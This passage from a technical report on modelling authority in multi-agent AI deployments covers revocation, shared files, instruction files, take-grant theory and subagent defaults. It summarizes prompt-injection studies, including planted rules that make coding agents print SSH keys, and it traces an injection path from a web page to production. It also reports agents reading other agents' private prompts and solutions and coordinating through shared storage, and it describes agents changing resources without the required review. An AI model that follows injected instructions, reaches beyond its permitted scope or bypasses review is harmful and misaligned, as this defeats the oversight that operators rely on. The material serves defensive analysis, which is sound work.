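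Suppose a company authorizes a planning agent and a billing agent. Both delegate to the same report agent, which delegates to a mail agent. If the planning agent withdraws its delegation, *T* is empty, because the report and mail agents are still reachable through the billing agent. A system that cancelled everything below the withdrawn edge would disable both and interrupt the billing agent's legitimate work. A system can also disable too few agents when a chain crosses company boundaries. If the mail agent belonged to another company and the only path to it were revoked, a system that searched only the first company's records would leave it active.

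A system must calculate the effects of simultaneous revocations together. If the planning and billing agents both withdraw, the report and mail agents should lose their authority. A system that tested each withdrawal separately against the original graph would find nothing to revoke either time.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and 13 of them had at least one agent with several sources of authority. The sample is too small to show how common such agents are in company deployments, but it suggests that a graph builder shouldn't assume every agent has a single parent.

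VERA's rule treats each path as sufficient on its own, so it doesn't fit group delegation, where losing one of the required approvals should end the agent's authority. The calculation also has to run separately for each permission. If the planning agent had granted the report agent write access and the billing agent had granted only read access, losing the planning agent's grant should leave the report agent active but without write access.

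The same test applies to invocation. In the Copilot Studio case, an administrator might remove the employee from the list of people who can chat with the agent, but the path to Azure remains if the employee also belongs to a security group with access. The reviewer should delete the edge from a copy of the graph and run the search again before treating the problem as fixed.

Withdrawing a delegation also may not stop work already under way. The OAuth standard doesn't require that revoking a token also revoke the tokens that services obtained in exchange for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", delegates that keep running after someone terminates their supervisor. If the company in the example removed O's delegation to C but left K in place, a running C could still write to the repository.

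## Edges through shared workspaces, repositories and instruction files

The research subagent R can influence the coding subagent C through the workspace W, even though R gives C no tasks, holds none of its credentials and cannot call it. R leaves notes in W, and C reads them before writing code. The graph represents this with a write edge from R to W and a read edge from W to C. *AgentFlow* recovers paths of this form from program code.

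Placing W as a node between R and C is more useful than drawing a single edge from R to C, though the path is longer. If a developer can also write to W, adding one edge from the developer to W creates a path to C. If a third agent starts reading W, one more edge creates a path to it from every existing writer.

### Reading that nobody planned

Agents can influence each other through a shared resource without knowing that other agents exist. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving values. The prompt described the store as the agent's own scratch space and mentioned no one else. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second the digits of 659838, without seeing each other's number, and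 both had to submit the product of the two sums. Each saved its own sum (34 and 39), listed the store's contents again, found an entry it had not written and read it. Both submitted the correct answer, 1326.

Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another, separately built version. When every agent had a private store with the same functions, this never happened in 50 runs of either version. The researchers cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI evaluations used a shared package cache as a message board.

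The result depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Some models hardly ever saved an intermediate result, so the other agents usually had nothing to find. GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 runs when its prompt included a sentence telling it to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 without it. The graph should include the read edge in both cases, because the agent's access is the same and a colleague could easily add such a sentence without thinking of it as a security change.

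*When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of AI coding teams, found similar behavior in a shared file system. Agents opened another agent's private prompt in 129 runs, although no prompt asked them to or forbade it. In 18 runs they read files from a different run, and in 16 of those 18 the files included a finished solution. Read edges should therefore be based on what each agent can access, not on the planned workflow. If C's account can open a folder, the graph needs an edge from that folder to C.

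### Data, instructions and code

How much influence the writer of a file gains depends on what the reader does with it.

| Use of the file | What its writer gains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Read as data | Choice of text the model sees, which may change what the agent does | W to C |
| Loaded as instructions | Guidance in every session that loads the file | F to C, F to O |
| Executed | Choice of commands, which run with the permissions of whatever executes them | P to J |

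C is supposed to treat R's notes as data, such as the name of a software library or a description of a bug. A mistake in the notes could end up in the code without any attack, but the notes could also contain instructions that R copied from a malicious web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. A database can be protected from this confusion because it processes commands and stored values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C argues that the worst case is equivalent to giving an attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

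Most attempts to steer an agent through the data it reads fail. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 test cases with malicious instructions in places such as emails, files and web pages. The attacks succeeded in 23.3% of cases against OpenAI's coding agent Codex and in 16.7% against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. A data-read edge should therefore mean only that the writer may be able to steer the reader. A path search must still cover everything the reader can do, because nobody knows in advance which tool a successful instruction would use.

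An agent can load an instruction file without first deciding whether it is relevant. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in its working directory and every directory above it. Anthropic describes their contents as context, "not enforced configuration". Someone who edits the instruction file F can suggest how C should write code in every later session, but cannot give C a new tool or token. The edge from F should lead to C's definition because F can influence more than one run, but it represents less authority than a co-author's edit edge.

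In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted harmful rules in such files and measured how often agents followed them during ordinary tasks. They ran ten trials for each combination of model and attack. One rule, in a file that the agents load automatically, told them to make every new Python file print the user's private SSH key, a login credential. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 80% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 30%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. Another rule asked for an old version of a software package, one with known vulnerabilities. This rule was in a preferences file that the agents read only if they chose to, but Opus 4.7 still installed the package in 90% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 80%.

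These rates show that a model may refuse an obviously harmful instruction and follow one that looks routine. They don't show which kind of file is more dangerous, because the rules differed as well as the files. A reviewer shouldn't delete an instruction edge just because a model passed one test, since the model may follow a different instruction and the company might switch models. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the SSH key attack across several sessions, Opus 4.7 refused every time but always left the rule in the file, where a weaker model could load it later.

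Text can also move from a data file into an instruction file. When the request for the vulnerable package was the only rule planted, GPT-5.2 never installed it, but in one example it moved the request into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads automatically. Getting an agent to overwrite its trusted files with text from an outside source was much harder and rarely worked in early attempts. The graph should still include this route, because C can change F through its token K and the orchestrator O loads F, so C can influence the agent that assigns C's work.

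Searching for familiar file names will miss some instruction edges. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import further files up to a depth of four, and all of them load with the original. If F imports the project's README, anyone who can edit the README can instruct the agents. Imports from outside the working directory generally need a person's approval when a project first uses them, and the graph can record this approval as a guard. An instruction file in a subdirectory loads when the agent opens another file there, so an agent that opens a file only to read its data may also load instructions.

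By default, Claude Code ignores a project's AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. If F is an AGENTS.md file, someone who can create a CLAUDE.md beside it can replace the guidance Claude Code receives without editing F. The graph therefore also needs an edge to the agent from the right to create files in that directory.

Claude Code can save notes for future sessions, and all working copies of the same repository on one machine share a single directory for these notes. Two sessions on different branches could therefore influence each other through them.

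Write access to a file gives the most reliable control when the file is executed. When the build job J runs a script from the repository P, no model decides whether to follow it. Whoever can change the script chooses commands that run with all the permissions of the deployment role D. Claude Code's hooks, which are shell commands that run at fixed points in a session, also run regardless of what the model decides. A settings file that defines hooks therefore needs an execution edge to the account that runs them, even though it looks like ordinary configuration. *Parallax* (2026) cites a case in which a hijacked GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, wrote malicious instructions into Claude Code's configuration files.

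A file may need more than one kind of edge. If C reads the build script to understand the product and J runs it, the script has a data-read edge to C and an execution edge to J. A reviewer who recorded only the data-read edge would badly underestimate what someone could do by editing the script.

### Replies to the orchestrator

When O delegates a task to R, R's reply becomes part of the text O uses to choose its next step, so the graph needs a reply edge from R to O as well as a delegation edge from O to R. Tool results also need edges, since the ticket server T may return text to O that a customer wrote.

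Anthropic explains that recent versions of Claude Code scan a subagent's final message for patterns that resemble instructions before the parent agent reads it. The scan disables imitations of the program's own control tags and adds a warning line for some matches, but it never removes or rewords the subagent's text. This may make some attacks harder, but it doesn't stop misleading replies. For example, a false statement that all the tests had passed would reach the parent agent unchanged.

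Claude Code subagents normally report to the main conversation, but a subagent with the SendMessage tool can also write to other named agents in the session. The graph should have a message edge from that subagent to each of those agents.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested such channels in a six-agent system for analyzing financial documents. Instructions hidden in one agent's output caused the receiving agent to act outside its permitted scope in 36% of attempts. Poisoned results caused the orchestrator to do the same in 28% of attempts when it combined the other agents' work. These are the highest rates among three models from 2024, including GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about how often current models would fail.

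An orchestrator can also respond to a reply by giving a subagent more authority. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator had to consult two subagents about an automated backup system, and one returned risky advice. The orchestrator put that subagent in charge of the work, with permission to write files and run commands, and limited the other to read-only research. The experiment had also given the subagents misleading labels, so the advice may not have been the only reason for this choice. Still, a reply edge to an orchestrator should lead to the permissions the orchestrator can grant as well as those it uses.

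O's fixed-format replies keep this influence small. R could not add a sentence of its own, but it could report "done" too early and cause C to start with incomplete notes.

### Parisel's influence graph

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Christophe Parisel, July 2026) combines shared resources and direct communication in a single model. Its graph has only agents as nodes. Each agent *U* has a set of actions *A*(*U*), such as reading one file or writing to another.

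An edge requires either a resource meeting or an agent-to-agent meeting. A resource meeting from *U* to *V* exists when *U* can write a resource that *V* can read. An agent-to-agent meeting exists when two agents can communicate directly. It has no direction, because Parisel assumes that even one-way delegation may let influence return through replies or files.

A meeting alone isn't enough for an edge. The model also measures how far apart the agents' resources are in the company, using a tree with the whole company at depth 0. In Parisel's example, Operations is at depth 1 and contains the Finance and Engineering departments at depth 2, which contain smaller divisions at depth 3. If the closest unit that contains two different resources *x* and *y* is at depth *D*, the distance between them is:

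*d*(*x*, *y*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

The factor *F* runs from 1 to 2 and reflects the sensitivity of the more sensitive resource. The distance from a resource to itself is 0. With *F* = 1.75, a Finance resource and an Engineering resource are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart, because the closest unit containing both is Operations. Two resources in Finance's Controls division are 1.75 × 1/128 = 0.013671875 apart.

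The influence potential Φ is the largest distance between the relevant resources of two agents that meet:

- For a resource meeting, Φ(*U* → *V*) is the largest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read.
- For an agent-to-agent meeting, it is the largest distance between any resource *U* can act on and any resource *V* can act on.
- If both kinds of meeting exist, the larger value applies.

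The company's security policy sets a threshold, θ. The graph includes an edge from *U* to *V* when the agents meet and Φ(*U* → *V*) ≥ θ. Elsewhere Parisel describes a high-impact potential as one above θ. Applying that stricter condition to the example, where θ is 0.21875, would remove three of the four edges because their potential is exactly θ.

Two of the agents in the example handle release requests. The requester writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a review queue. The decider reads that queue and a deployment policy, then writes its decision to another queue, which the requester reads.

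| Direction | Shared resource | Resources that set the potential | Φ | Edge at θ = 0.21875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester to decider | Review queue | Market-risk report (Finance) and deployment policy (Engineering) | 0.21875 | Kept |
| Decider to requester | Decision queue | Decision queue and requested release (both Finance Controls) | 0.013671875 | Dropped |

The market-risk report and the deployment policy determine the first potential, even though the decider never reads the report. Φ measures how widely the agents have access across the company. The shared queue shows only that the agents can influence each other.

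Parisel defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own actions together with those of every agent it can reach:

*E*(*U*) = the union of *A*(*V*) for *V* = *U* and every *V* reachable from *U*

The requester has four actions and can reach the decider, which has three, so the requester's effective autonomy contains seven actions. The decider's effective autonomy contains only its own three, because the model leaves out the edge back to the requester. Counting every action of a reachable agent is deliberately cautious, since the requester may be able to influence a decision without being able to make the decider do everything it has permission to do.

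Even without the edge, the model captures the decider's power over the release in this case because it records approvals in a separate relation. The model flags the pair because the requester can influence the agent that approves its access. Parisel constructed the example to illustrate the definitions and reports no test on a real deployment. It remains for future work to determine how to choose θ and how accurate the resulting warnings are.

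### What the threshold can hide

A smaller case shows a problem with using this graph to find everything an agent can affect. Suppose *U* can only write *x*₁, while *V* can read *x*₁ and write *x*₂, which belongs to another department. The two agents cannot communicate directly.

1. *U* can write a resource that *V* can read, so there is a resource meeting from *U* to *V*.
2. *U*'s only write and *V*'s only read involve the same resource, so Φ(*U* → *V*) = *d*(*x*₁, *x*₁) = 0.
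3. If θ is greater than 0, there is no edge. *U*'s effective autonomy contains only its own permission to write *x*₁.
4. If θ is 0, the edge stays, and *U*'s effective autonomy also includes *V*'s permission to write *x*₂.

Any positive threshold therefore hides *U*'s influence on *x*₂, no matter how sensitive *x*₂ is. The formula for resource meetings uses what *U* writes and what *V* reads, but not what *V* writes. If the agents could also message each other, the agent-to-agent formula would include *V*'s writes and give a potential above 0.

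This can happen without an attacker. *U* might be a sales agent that leaves requests in a shared file, and *V* a finance agent that maintains the company's price list. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that change resources they own as favors to other agents, without the required review. If *V* changed a price because *U* asked, *V* would stay within its permissions but bypass the company's process for approving prices.

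Parisel says the purpose is to screen for high-impact relations, and intentionally sets the distance at a shared resource to zero because ordinary access controls are supposed to govern what happens there. The threshold may be useful to a company that wants a short list of agent pairs whose access spans distant departments. But with the threshold applied, the graph cannot show that *U* has no influence on *x*₂, and effective autonomy is no longer a worst-case estimate.

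Including *V*'s writes in the formula would fix this case, but not longer chains. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are in the same division, and a third agent, *Z*, reads *x*₂ and writes *x*₃ in a distant department. The threshold could remove the short edge from *U* to *V* while keeping the longer one from *V* to *Z*. A search from *U* would then stop at *U* and miss the route to *x*₃.

The example deployment could lose an important edge in the same way. If W and P belong to one department at depth 2, the potential from R to C through W is at most 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625. This is below Parisel's threshold of 0.21875, so the model would drop the edge, even though C's token gives attackers a reason to target R's notes.

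It is safer to search with θ = 0, which keeps every meeting, and then use distance to decide which results to review first. This produces more paths to check, but a low score can delay a path's review without removing the path from the results.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) measures authority without such a threshold, based on which outcomes remain reachable by any route in the model and which participants each outcome requires. If a change to the price list were one of those outcomes, it would count no matter how close the agents' resources were. But the method weights all outcomes equally, so a reviewer would still have to decide which ones matter most. It can also underestimate the system's total authority if a route is missing from the model.

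## Spawned agents and permissions that change

All the edges described so far exist when a reviewer draws the graph. Once the deployment is running, the orchestrator O may start more subagents, one agent may hand a token to another, and an administrator may change a role. A route to production could therefore appear later, even if the original graph was complete. The rules for adding nodes and edges determine how much a reviewer can establish in advance.

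### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, each column is an object (subjects also count as objects), and the cell *P*[*s*, *o*] lists the rights of *s* over *o*. Programs change the table by running commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a fixed sequence of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object.

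The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, run from a starting matrix, can lead to one that enters a right *r* into a cell that did not contain it. If so, the matrix is unsafe for *r*. In an agent deployment, *r* might be the right to write to production, and a command might create a subagent and give it a tool. Entering a right counts as a leak even if the same command immediately deletes it, because a program could copy a file in between.

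| Commands the system allows | Answer to the safety question |
|---|---|
| Any commands of this form | Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer in every case |
| Only commands with a single operation | Decidable |
| No commands that create subjects or objects | Decidable, but PSPACE-complete, so probably very slow in the worst case |

Harrison and colleagues prove undecidability by using permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. They represent each cell of the tape as a subject, and the cell's symbol as a right the subject has over itself. To extend the tape, a command creates another subject. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine.

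When each command has only one operation, the proof puts a limit on how long a leak can take. Commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so deleting something never helps and the search can ignore deletions. It can also merge everything the commands create into a single subject. With *g* kinds of right, |*S*₀| subjects and |*O*₀| objects at the start, the shortest route to a leak needs at most this many commands before the one that leaks:

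*g*(|*S*₀| + 1)(|*O*₀| + 1) + 1

If each command performs only one operation, and a system starts with 4 rights, 5 subjects and 13 objects, any right that can leak can do so within 337 commands. Creating an agent and giving it a tool takes two operations, so this result doesn't cover spawning. Harrison and colleagues considered such single-operation systems unrealistic.

The 1976 paper proves that safety is undecidable for some update rules. Miller and Shapiro call designing such rules "depressingly easy", but they warn that people often misread the paper as proving that safety is never decidable. They cite three protection systems for which researchers have shown that safety is decidable.

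Undecidability rules out an algorithm that is always exact, but a reviewer can still replace complicated rules with simpler ones that allow at least as much, then analyze those. A right that cannot leak under the looser rules cannot leak under the real ones, while a right that can leak under the looser rules may or may not leak in the real system.

### The take-grant model

The take-grant model has rules simple enough for a fast, exact test. Its graph contains subjects, which can act, and objects such as files, which cannot. As in Miller and Shapiro's diagrams, an edge runs from the holder of a right to the thing the right applies to. The rights include read and write, plus two special ones called take and grant. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, gives four rules, in which *x* is always a subject:

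- **Take:** if *x* has the take right over *y*, it can acquire any right that *y* has over *z*.
- **Grant:** if *x* has the grant right over *y*, it can give *y* any right that *x* has over *z*.
- **Create:** *x* can add a new subject or object and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up rights that it has.

An island is a group of subjects, as large as possible, connected by take or grant edges in either direction with no objects in between. A bridge is a path between two subjects that can carry rights from one island to another. In one kind, all the edges are take edges pointing the same way. In the other, take edges lead inward from both ends to a single grant edge, which may point in either direction.

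The can-share theorem states when *x* can eventually acquire a right *α* over *y*. Either *x* has the right already, or all of these conditions hold:

1. Some node *s* has *α* over *y*.
2. Some subject *p*′ is *x* itself, or has a path to *x* made of any number of take edges followed by one grant edge.
3. Some subject *s*′ is *s* itself, or has a path of take edges to *s*.
4. A chain of islands connects *p*′ to *s*′, with a bridge from each island to the next.

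In other words, *s*′ can collect the right, it can pass through the islands and bridges, and *p*′ can deliver it. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the starting graph, even though subjects can create any number of new nodes.

Bishop calls the model mono-operational, the 1976 paper's term for systems with one operation per command. The term is a little loose here because the create rule both adds a node and gives the creator rights over it. But the fast test has its own proof, so it applies to spawning even where the 1976 result does not.

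### An orchestrator that can pass on rights

Spawning an agent corresponds to the create rule. Delegation corresponds to the grant rule only if the orchestrator can pass on rights along with the task. In the example deployment, O sends the coding subagent C a task but no rights, so there is no grant edge between them.

Suppose the company changes this, so that O can give tools and tokens to both C and the research subagent R. O now has a grant edge to each, and all three are on one island. Rights might seem to flow only downward from O, but Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, illustrate how they can also flow the other way. If O and C cooperate, O can acquire C's right to write to the repository P:

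1. O creates a new object, N, with take and grant rights over it.
2. O grants C the grant right over N.
3. C grants N the right to write to P.
4. O takes that right from N.

N might be a shared store for secrets. O can then grant the right to R, the agent that reads pages written by strangers. A similar sequence moves rights backward along a take edge, so any subject on an island can acquire any right that another subject there has. A reviewer who assumes full cooperation should therefore treat an orchestrator and the subagents it can grant rights to as sharing all their rights. Under that assumption, R's short list of permissions does not limit what R might be able to do later.

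Cooperation here means only that the subjects apply the rules. C might do so because text from a web page misled it. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) also analyzes theft, in which the original holders of a right never grant it to anyone. A thief can still obtain the right if it can acquire the take right over a holder. Forbidding C to grant its write access to others would therefore not stop an agent with the take right over C from taking that access.

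Snyder also shows how to find the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread. In the example, that number is two, O and C, since R only receives. Bishop and Snyder suggest using this number to estimate how likely a transfer is, because many collaborators are harder to recruit than a few. That reasoning seems less convincing for AI agents, because ten agents may run the same model and load the same instruction file, so a single sentence could influence them all.

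### Rules for information

Bishop and Snyder introduce four rules for information, which can spread even when rights do not. Each rule adds a dashed edge to show that *x* can obtain information from *z*.

| Rule | Starting situation | Who must be a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Post | *z* can write to *y*, and *x* can read *y* | *x* and *z* |
| Pass | *y* can read *z* and write to *x* | *y* |
| Spy | *x* can read *y*, and *y* can read *z* | *x* and *y* |
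| Find | *z* can write to *y*, and *y* can write to *x* | *y* and *z* |

The shared workspace W is a case of post, because R writes to it and C reads it. If C copies a note from W into P, that is a case of pass. The dashed edges run from the receiver of information to its source, so they have to be reversed in an authority graph.

Information cannot pass directly from one object to another, because objects cannot act. A malicious note in W can reach the instruction file F only if some program reads W and writes to F.

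Some routes can be found only by using both sets of rules together. In an example from Bishop and Snyder, two users, Baker and Charlie, share a mailbox, and a third, Abel, has the take right over Baker. Charlie puts a copy of a private file in the mailbox, perhaps thinking that only Baker will see it. Abel takes Baker's right to read the mailbox and then reads the copy. An orchestrator that could use a subagent's connections might read messages that other agents send to the subagent in the same way. The test for the combined rules also takes linear time.

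### When reading a token gives permission

The take-grant model treats rights and information separately, but Bishop points out that a capability, the data that grants access in capability systems, is itself information, consisting of an address and a set of rights. The model can still separate rights from information because these systems prevent ordinary programs from making or altering capabilities.

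Nothing comparable protects a bearer token such as K, a string that works for anyone who has it. Suppose C mistakenly writes K into F. O loads F, so by the post rule O can obtain information from C. No take or grant edge connects O and C in the original deployment, so by the can-share test O can never write to P. But O can now use K to write to P, and someone relying on the test could approve an unsafe launch.

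Miller and Shapiro's model handles such secrets differently. It treats a private key as data, which means that anyone who can work out or learn its value can have it. An authority graph can apply the same idea with one more rule, which uses the set Priv(*k*) of rights that credential *k* gives:

If *x* can learn *k*, then *x* gains *r* over *o* for every (*o*, *r*) in Priv(*k*).

The new rights may let *x* read further secrets, so the analysis has to repeat the rule until it adds no more rights. The repetition eventually stops because the numbers of nodes and rights are finite. The rule assumes that reading a credential is enough to use it. If a service also checks the caller's network address, for example, the graph should include that check as a guard.

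### Credit for known behavior

Miller and Shapiro describe two bounds on what a subject might be able to do. The arrangement-only bound considers just the arrangement of permissions and assumes that programs may do anything those permissions allow. The partially behavioral bound also takes into account how some programs are known to behave. Both bounds can apply to permission or to authority. As long as the assumptions about behavior are correct, they are related as follows:

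actual authority ⊆ partially behavioral bound ⊆ arrangement-only bound

Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol and be able to withdraw it later. She gives him access to a small program called a Caretaker, which forwards his messages to Carol until Alice tells it to stop. The Caretaker's permissions would also let it give Bob direct access to Carol, which Alice could not withdraw, but we can tell from its few lines of code that it never does.

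Harrison and colleagues similarly suggested deleting "reliable" subjects from the matrix before testing it. Without this step, the answer is often trivially "unsafe", because a file's owner can always give access away. An administrator who can assign any role has the same effect on an authority graph, so the reviewer has to state which administrators the analysis trusts. But deleting a Caretaker would be wrong, because it would also remove the access that Bob really has.

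In a deployment, a reviewer should trust only programs that do something narrow, whose code the reviewer can read and the agents cannot change. The ticket server T qualifies if the company runs it, because a reviewer can check that T offers only ticket functions and never returns a password. If another company runs T, that company's customers cannot see what else T is connected to, so a reviewer should not trust it. Miller and Shapiro call such a program an uncontrolled subject.

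The fixed-format replies to O resemble another of their examples, a "data diode" that passes whole numbers in one direction and nothing else. The format should count as a restriction only if ordinary code rejects every other kind of reply, since an instruction in R's prompt isn't enough. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code. An instruction not to delegate only steers the model, while the program enforces limits on nesting, simultaneous subagents and spending whatever the model does.

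Some restrictions are weaker than they look. Anthropic's example code reviewer agent has no tools for editing or writing files, but Anthropic notes that it can still change them through the shell. Another example agent is meant only to read a database. Its hook runs a script that checks each shell command and blocks those that contain SQL write operations. On macOS and Linux, the hook fails and blocks nothing unless the script is executable. Anyone assessing the deployment should test such a script before counting it as a restriction, and even then should count it as blocking only the operations it recognizes.

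Credit also depends on who analyzes the graph. In Miller and Shapiro's account, two parties can study the same graph and rely on different programs. The company may trust T because it wrote the code, while a customer whose tickets are stored there has no reason to. The graph should record who checked each program and which version, since an update could invalidate the result.

### One node for many spawned agents

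The node that represents all future runs of an agent definition can also serve as a template for the agents spawned from that definition. Each agent that can create them has a spawn edge to the template. If the spawned agents can create more of their own kind, the template also has a spawn edge to itself. The template must have every permission that any spawned agent might ever have.

The older proofs suggest why a finite graph can be enough. In the take-grant model, each node created later is connected to the original graph through a single original subject, which Bishop and Snyder call its "father". Their proof uses the father in place of its descendants. The 1976 proof combines created objects into a single subject with all their rights, so any command that worked for one of them also works for the combined subject.

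That argument relies on commands checking only for the presence of rights. Suppose the company lets an agent approve a code change only if the agent did not write it. If two subagents are created from the same definition, one can write a change and the other can approve it. A template node representing both would count as the author and fail the check, so the graph would omit a route that exists. The reviewer can avoid this by ignoring this kind of condition or by using two template nodes.

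A template can also create false routes. Suppose a company starts one support agent per customer, and each agent can read only its own customer's files. A single template for all these agents would be able to read everyone's files, so the graph would show that each customer's data could reach every other customer. If all the agents have the same setup, the reviewer can avoid this by using two templates, one for a chosen customer's agent and one for all the others, and checking for a path between them.

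The graph also needs an edge from the source of each agent's task to the template. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental feature of Codex that creates one worker for each row of a spreadsheet. Each worker gets the same instruction, filled in with values from its row. One template can represent all the workers, but anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can add workers and change part of each worker's instruction.

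### What subagents inherit by default

To fill in a template, the reviewer needs to know what a new agent receives when its definition doesn't specify tools. The following defaults come from OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026 and, as of late November 2026, from Anthropic's documentation and *Subagents*, from the documentation for Cursor, another coding tool.

| Product | Tools | Other defaults | Layers of subagents |
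|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The main conversation's built-in and MCP tools, with some built-in tools removed | Same permission mode as the main conversation | 3 |
| Codex | The parent session's MCP servers | Same sandbox policy as the parent | 1 |
| Cursor | All the parent's tools, including MCP tools | Same working copy of the project | 2 |

Codex allows six agent threads to be open at once. Claude Code allows 20 subagents to run at once, with no limit on how many a session creates in total. In all three products, subagents keep the access they inherit unless the company narrows it. In Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, a custom subagent whose definition lists no tools gets none, whereas the same omission in another product can give it almost all of them.

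Subagents can also use credentials that aren't listed in their definitions. When a Claude Code subagent refers to an MCP server that the session already uses, it shares the parent's connection and presumably its login. A subagent with shell access may be able to read any token stored on the machine, unless a sandbox prevents it. Claude Code can also create a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, including any tokens that appeared in it.

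A child can have access that its parent lacks. A Claude Code subagent definition can connect the subagent to an MCP server that isn't available in the main conversation. The parent cannot call that server, but it can prompt the child to do so, which gives the parent authority without permission. A reviewer who assumed that a child's access is always a subset of its parent's would miss this authority.

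A restriction in a subagent's definition may not apply at run time. Claude Code ignores the permission mode set there if the main conversation is in one of three more permissive modes, including one that bypasses permission checks. Codex likewise applies choices the user made during the session, even if the agent's file sets stricter defaults. Unless the company blocks the permissive modes, the template should include the access they allow.

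When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission, the user can approve a single call or give an approval that lasts for the rest of the session. A lasting approval applies to the whole session, including the main conversation, so if the user gave one to R, other agents in the session could use it too. The graph should treat such an approval as a grant to every agent in the session.

When a Claude Code agent runs as the main session, its definition can list the subagent types it may create. Claude Code ignores this list in a subagent's definition, so the graph needs a spawn edge from any subagent allowed to create others to every available type.

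Agents may also be able to create new types of agent. Claude Code watches the folders that contain agent definitions and normally uses a new or edited file within a few seconds. If P contains such a folder, C can use K to edit the definitions in it. Once the edits reach O's working copy, they affect the agents that O starts later. Cursor also reads the project's .claude/agents folder, so one edited file could change agents in both products. The graph needs a node for the folder, with an edge to a template for agents that nobody has defined yet.

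The permissions a subagent inherits can change even when the company's own files stay the same. In a bug report to Cursor, *Automation subagents lost all inherited MCP tools since Jul 31*, a user describes a cloud automation whose subagents inherited connections to services such as Datadog and Slack for about ten days, then lost them all. That fault reduced access, but another could increase it. A careful reviewer would start one subagent of each type, compare the tools it receives with those in the template, and repeat the check after product updates.

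## Computing what an agent can reach

The graph of the example deployment has 13 nodes and 15 edges. Five edges carry information or instructions (R→W, W→C, P→F, F→C and F→O), and two carry tasks (O→R and O→C). The other eight represent credentials, calls, identities and ordinary permissions (C→K, K→P, P→J, J→D, D→B, O→T, T→S and S→Q). The graph leaves out the subagents' replies to O, on the assumption that ordinary code enforces their fixed format. A short algorithm can determine whether the research subagent R can affect the production bucket B.

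### Breadth-first search

Breadth-first search finds every node reachable from a starting node *s*, nearest first. A node's distance is the number of edges on the shortest path to it from *s*.

1. Mark *s* as found, give it distance 0 and put it in a queue.
2. Take the first node, *u*, out of the queue.
3. For each edge from *u* to a node *v* that the search has not yet found, mark *v* as found and give it a distance one greater than *u*'s. Record *u* as its predecessor and put *v* at the end of the queue.
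4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

Each node leaves the queue at most once, and the search examines each edge at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to |*V*| + |*E*|. Starting from R, the search proceeds as follows:

| Distance | Nodes found | Edges followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | R→W |
| 2 | C | W→C |
| 3 | K | C→K |
| 4 | P | K→P |
| 5 | F, J | P→F, P→J |
| 6 | O, D | F→O, J→D |
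| 7 | T, B | O→T, D→B |
| 8 | S | T→S |
| 9 | Q | S→Q |

R reaches all 12 other nodes. The three edges missing from the table (F→C, O→R and O→C) lead to nodes the search has already found.

Following predecessors back from B gives the path R→W→C→K→P→J→D→B. R copies a malicious instruction from a web page into its notes, and C reads the notes and writes code as instructed. K lets C put that code into P, and J publishes it under the identity D. Every component stays within its permissions. The distance of 7 is a poor guide to the attack's difficulty, because once C has written the code, the remaining steps are routine.

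R, W, C, K, P, F and O form a loop, so influence over any one of them can spread to the other six. The three agents have very different permissions but, in this graph, the same effective authority. Searching backward from B finds nine nodes that can affect production: the seven in the loop, plus J and D.

### Human review as a guard

Suppose the company now protects its main branch, so that a person must approve every change to it and only approved changes start J. P becomes two nodes, U for the unreviewed branches and M for the main branch, which makes 14 nodes in all. K can write only to U, and the edge from U to M has human review as its guard.

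The search can treat a guard in two ways. If it skips the guarded edge, the result is what R can reach as long as nobody approves a harmful change. If it follows the edge, the result is what R can reach when review fails. The three guarded cases in this table skip the edge:

| Case | Nodes R reaches | Count | Production (B) | Ticket database (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | All | 12 of 12 | Distance 7 | Distance 9 |
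| Review; agents load F from M | W, C, K, U | 4 of 13 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Review; agents load F from U | W, C, K, U, F, O, T, S, Q | 9 of 13 | Out of reach | Distance 9 |
| Review; agents load F from M; free-text replies | W, C, K, U, O, T, S, Q | 8 of 13 | Out of reach | Distance 4 |

With F on the main branch, review protects the agents' instructions as well as the product. R can still mislead C and put bad code on the unreviewed branches, but nothing else loads or runs anything from those branches.

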